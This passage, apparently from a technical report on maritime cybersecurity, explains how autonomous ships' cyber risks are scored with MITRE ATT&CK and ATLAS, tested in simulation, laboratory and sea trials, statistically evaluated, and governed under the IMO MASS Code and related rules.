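iTrust used a method built for cyberattacks. It draws on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit organisation MITRE. *Assessing Cyber Risk in Cyber-Physical Systems Using the ATT&CK Framework* introduced the method for autonomous passenger ships. Yousaf, Amro and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber risk assessment of cyber-enabled autonomous cargo vessel*, extended it with ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. The catalogues give assessors a ready-made list of attacks, so less depends on what they happen to think of.

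For each attack on each component, the method calculates

*R* = *L* × *I* × *D*

where *L* is the likelihood of the attack, *I* its impact and *D* the share of the risk that existing protections leave. The example below applies this to the ship that false satellite positions push towards a shoal. The closest technique in the catalogue is "Spoof Reporting Message", which means sending a control system false reports.

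The likelihood comes from a standard formula for how easy an attack is. The attacker has to be nearby (0.62) and the attack is difficult (0.44), but it needs no password (0.85) and no mistake by a user (0.85):

*L* = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.6

The highest possible score is 3.9. The formula does not include how often the attack is attempted, so a ship in the Persian Gulf gets the same score as one in a quiet fjord. An owner should raise the score for ships in known hotspots.

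To calculate the impact, assessors weight each kind of harm and multiply it by the component's importance, from 0 to 1. With invented values for safety, operations and money, in that order,

*I* = (5 × 0.9) + (3 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.6) = 8.1

Without protection, *D* is 1 and the risk is 1.6 × 8.1, or about 13. Suppose the owner and flag state count a risk below 3 as low and one above 9 as high. The values of *D* that follow are also invented.

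| Defence | *D* | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 13.0 | High |
| Antenna that rejects signals from unexpected directions | 0.7 | 9.1 | High |
| Receiver that monitors signal quality | 0.5 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Fixed rule that checks the position against radar and a charted coast | 0.2 | 2.6 | Low |
| All three | 0.2 | 2.6 | Low |

The owner would choose the radar check. Adding the other two does not improve the score, because the method counts only the most effective defence. Multiplying the three values of *D* would give a risk of 0.9, but this is valid only if the defences fail independently.

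In open sea there is no coast for the radar to detect, so the best remaining defence is the receiver and the risk rises to 6.5. The owner then needs another check, such as one based on inertial sensors, or has to keep the ship near land. If cheaper spoofing equipment made the attack easy, *L* would rise to 2.8 and the risk with the radar check would rise to 4.5, which is medium. Assessors should therefore review the line regularly even if nothing on the ship has changed.

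A reviewer should check how an assessor combined the risk scores as carefully as the individual entries, because hundreds of minor risks can push a system with more serious ones down the ranking. Yousaf and colleagues found 3 high, 48 medium and 5,776 low risks across 29 components, and iTrust's published counts add up to the same totals. Both rank the navigation and situational awareness system first, but iTrust ranks ballast water second, while Yousaf and colleagues rank engine monitoring second. This is probably because ballast water has more of the serious risks, while engine monitoring has nearly 600 low ones that add up.

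iTrust also left the remote operations centre out of the scoring and simply assumed that it was high-risk. An owner has to assess it separately.

These methods take a lot of work. *STPA-Cyber* (Yousaf, Gunawan and colleagues, 2025) calls all existing frameworks cumbersome to apply to modern ships and proposes a semi-automated one based on system-theoretic process analysis. IMO includes this analysis among its suggested methods.

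### From simulation to the open sea

The risk assessment assumed that the radar check removes 80% of the risk. Under the Code, the builder should verify such assumptions through the test plan.

Simulation is the cheapest way to start testing. A computer can run thousands of attacks overnight, including ones that would wreck a real ship. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test, but says they should not replace it. A simulation includes only what its developers put in, and they may not know, for example, that a certain radar freezes for 20 seconds when it receives a malformed message.

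Testing real equipment in a laboratory can reveal this kind of fault. The University of Plymouth's Cyber-SHIP Lab connects equipment from real ships' bridges so that researchers can attack it safely. A builder can use such a laboratory to feed false signals to the same model of receiver the ship carries, and to measure how long each computer takes to restart. The builder should use those measurements to update the simulation. A laboratory still can't reproduce the ship's motion, a corroded connector or a tired operator ashore.

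In an attack exercise, hired teams try to break in. One team should start with only public information, to show how hard it is to get in. Another should start with the network plans and an ordinary user's password, to show what happens once someone is inside. Operators should not know when the attack will begin, because they will respond faster than usual if they expect an alarm. The Code also calls for remote operators to take part in realistic tests before certification.

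The most important trial at sea is to cut the link. It needs open water, a support boat and a separate way to take control that the test does not affect, such as a small crew aboard for the day. The testers then follow five steps:

1. Disconnect every link at once, without warning the operators.
2. Record how long the ship takes to notice and which fallback state it enters.
3. Keep the link down for as long as the worst outage in the risk assessment, because a ship may behave well for ten minutes and badly after two hours.
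4. Send a command with a wrong authentication tag as the link returns, and check that the ship rejects it.
5. Repeat the test during a turn, during a software update and while the defence has a computer isolated.

The testers should also repeat the test with a false satellite position, since an attacker may combine the two attacks. This part needs official permission and the same cable feed as the harbour test.

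### What 300 successful trials prove

If a defence has a chance *p* of failing in each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

A builder whose defence passes 300 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

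Trials at sea are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, and twenty trials in which the ship responded correctly to a cut link would show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Sea trials are mainly useful for checking the simulation. If the real ship takes twice as long to stop as the simulated one, the 300 simulated successes are weak evidence that the defence will work on the real ship.

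The builder can use similar statistics to test the risk assessment's assumption that the radar check catches 80% of false positions. If the check caught 255 of 300 in trials, or 85%, the builder could be 95% confident that its true detection rate is above about 81%. That would support the assumption, provided the trials resembled the attacks the ship will face.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester makes 300 trials by adding slightly different noise to 30 recorded attacks, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. The limit would then be nearly 10%.

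The 1% figure does not hold against an attacker who adapts, because it applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. A real attacker looks for one that works. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to spoof the ship and its defence fails against five of them. A tester who picks 300 at random has a 22% chance of seeing no failure. The tester's claim that the defence fails less than 1% of the time would then be correct for random attacks, since the true rate is 0.5%. But an attacker with a copy of the detector could try random variants on it and find one of the five after about 200 attempts on average, which would take less than three and a half hours at a minute each. The attacker could then use that variant every time, against every ship with the same software.

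More random trials don't solve this, but the report of an attack exercise can help if it states what the team knew, how long they had and how far they got. A finding such as "Four specialists with full access to the design failed to move the ship more than 60 m off its track in three weeks" is better evidence about a determined attacker than 300 successes are. It is still weak evidence about an attacker with three months, or with better AI tools than the team had.

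Evidence is strongest for limits that hold whatever the attacker does. A gatekeeper that decides from 20 on-off signals has about a million possible inputs, and a computer can check them all to confirm that the gatekeeper never isolates both steering controllers. Timers add cases, but a simple design keeps the number manageable. No one can check every possible input to a neural network this way, which is a good reason to have something simpler enforce the final limit on its actions.

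### Defences that keep learning

Under the Code, software should be explainable in all its decision-making processes throughout its working life, and owners should keep testing it for as long as they use it. This is difficult for a learned detector because even its designers may be unable to explain why it flagged a particular minute of traffic, and retraining may change the result.

An owner might retrain the detector every month to keep up with the seasons and the state of the hull. Each new version affects the ship's security, so a flag state could treat it as a major modification and ask for an additional survey 12 times a year. Freezing the detector between annual surveys would avoid the extra surveys, but false alarms might then increase until operators ignored them.

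A better arrangement would be to approve the procedure for changing the detector in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for some medical devices that use machine learning. IMO leaves room for it at sea, because a flag state may accept an alternative approval process. The approved plan could contain these conditions:

- Retraining may change the detector's internal values, but not its inputs, the responses it can trigger or the gatekeeper.
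- Each version has to pass a test on recorded attacks that the surveyor holds and the developer never sees. The surveyor reports only a pass or a fail and adds new attacks regularly.
- The surveyor compares each version with the one first approved. If each could be one percentage point worse than the last, detection could fall from 90% to 78% in a year without any version failing.
- The new version runs beside the old one for a week before it takes over. The single detector in the earlier example would raise about 60 false alarms in that time, enough to reveal a version that raised twice as many.
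- The ship keeps the previous version and returns to it if the new one exceeds an agreed number of alarms.
- The owner records the training data, test results and hash of every version.

The Code's demand for explanation is partly that staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that auditors should be able to examine the methods and data sources. The owner's records would cover much of this. To explain an individual alarm, the detector can list the readings that contributed most and their normal range. A surveyor can test that explanation by replacing those readings with normal values and running the detector again. If the alarm remains, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

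This might not satisfy a flag state that reads "all decision-making processes" strictly. The owner's best answer is to leave the decision to a fixed rule, such as the rudder limit described earlier. The detector's score is then the only part that is hard to explain, and the surveyor can test how often it is right.

A language model that proposes responses is harder to approve in this way because its supplier may change it without telling the owner. The owner should keep a fixed copy on board and treat a replacement as a new system.

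### Which rules apply to whom

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary for now. Under the timetable in IMO (2026), work on a mandatory version takes place in 2028, member states adopt it by 1 July 2030 and it enters into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments are to collect experience with the voluntary version. According to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), they will submit data on how the Code works in practice and use it to identify necessary changes. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee was due to consider the framework for collecting this experience at its December 2026 session. Owners who seek approval now should keep their raw test data, because the mandatory version may require different evidence.

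Other rules cover parts of the same problem.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | Cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, and their remote operations centres | Voluntary, with a mandatory version planned for 2032 |
| IACS E26 and E27 | New passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages | Mandatory for building contracts from July 2024 |
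| US Coast Guard cyber rule | US-flagged vessels, port facilities and large offshore oil and gas facilities that need federal security plans | In force since July 2025 |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Mainly medium-sized and large companies in energy, transport and other important sectors | Applies through national laws |

The Coast Guard rule, as published in January 2025, gave owners until July 2027 to submit a cybersecurity plan. It does not cover foreign ships, so it would not have applied to the Liberian-flagged VL Prosperity even as the tanker approached Texas. NIS2 tightens requirements for risk management and incident reporting, with penalties for companies that do not comply, according to Riviera. It applies to shipping companies but not to their vessels, so a company's remote operations centre may have stricter legal duties than the ship it steers.

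There is also a proposal at IMO for a separate Maritime Cyber Code. While it remains a proposal, it binds nobody.

Most craft that now sail with no one aboard fall outside the MASS Code. It excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, which leaves out the US Navy's fleet. It also excludes passenger ships such as the Olympia Dream Seto. IMO invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable to ships below 500 gross tonnage, but these ships, including small survey vessels like Reach Remote 1, still depend on national approval. Underwater vehicles fall outside the Code because it covers only surface ships.

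A different patchwork of rules covers fixed installations. The Coast Guard rule covers an unattended oil or gas platform only if it produces more than 100,000 barrels of oil or 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, so it misses most small platforms. It does not cover offshore wind farms. In the EU, NIS2 can cover the company that runs a wind farm, but it does not require anyone to cut the farm's link and check how the turbines respond.

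Buyers of these systems can fill some of the gaps by contract. They can ask the supplier for the documents the MASS Code calls for, a test before payment with the communications link cut, and the right to repeat an attack exercise after every major update.
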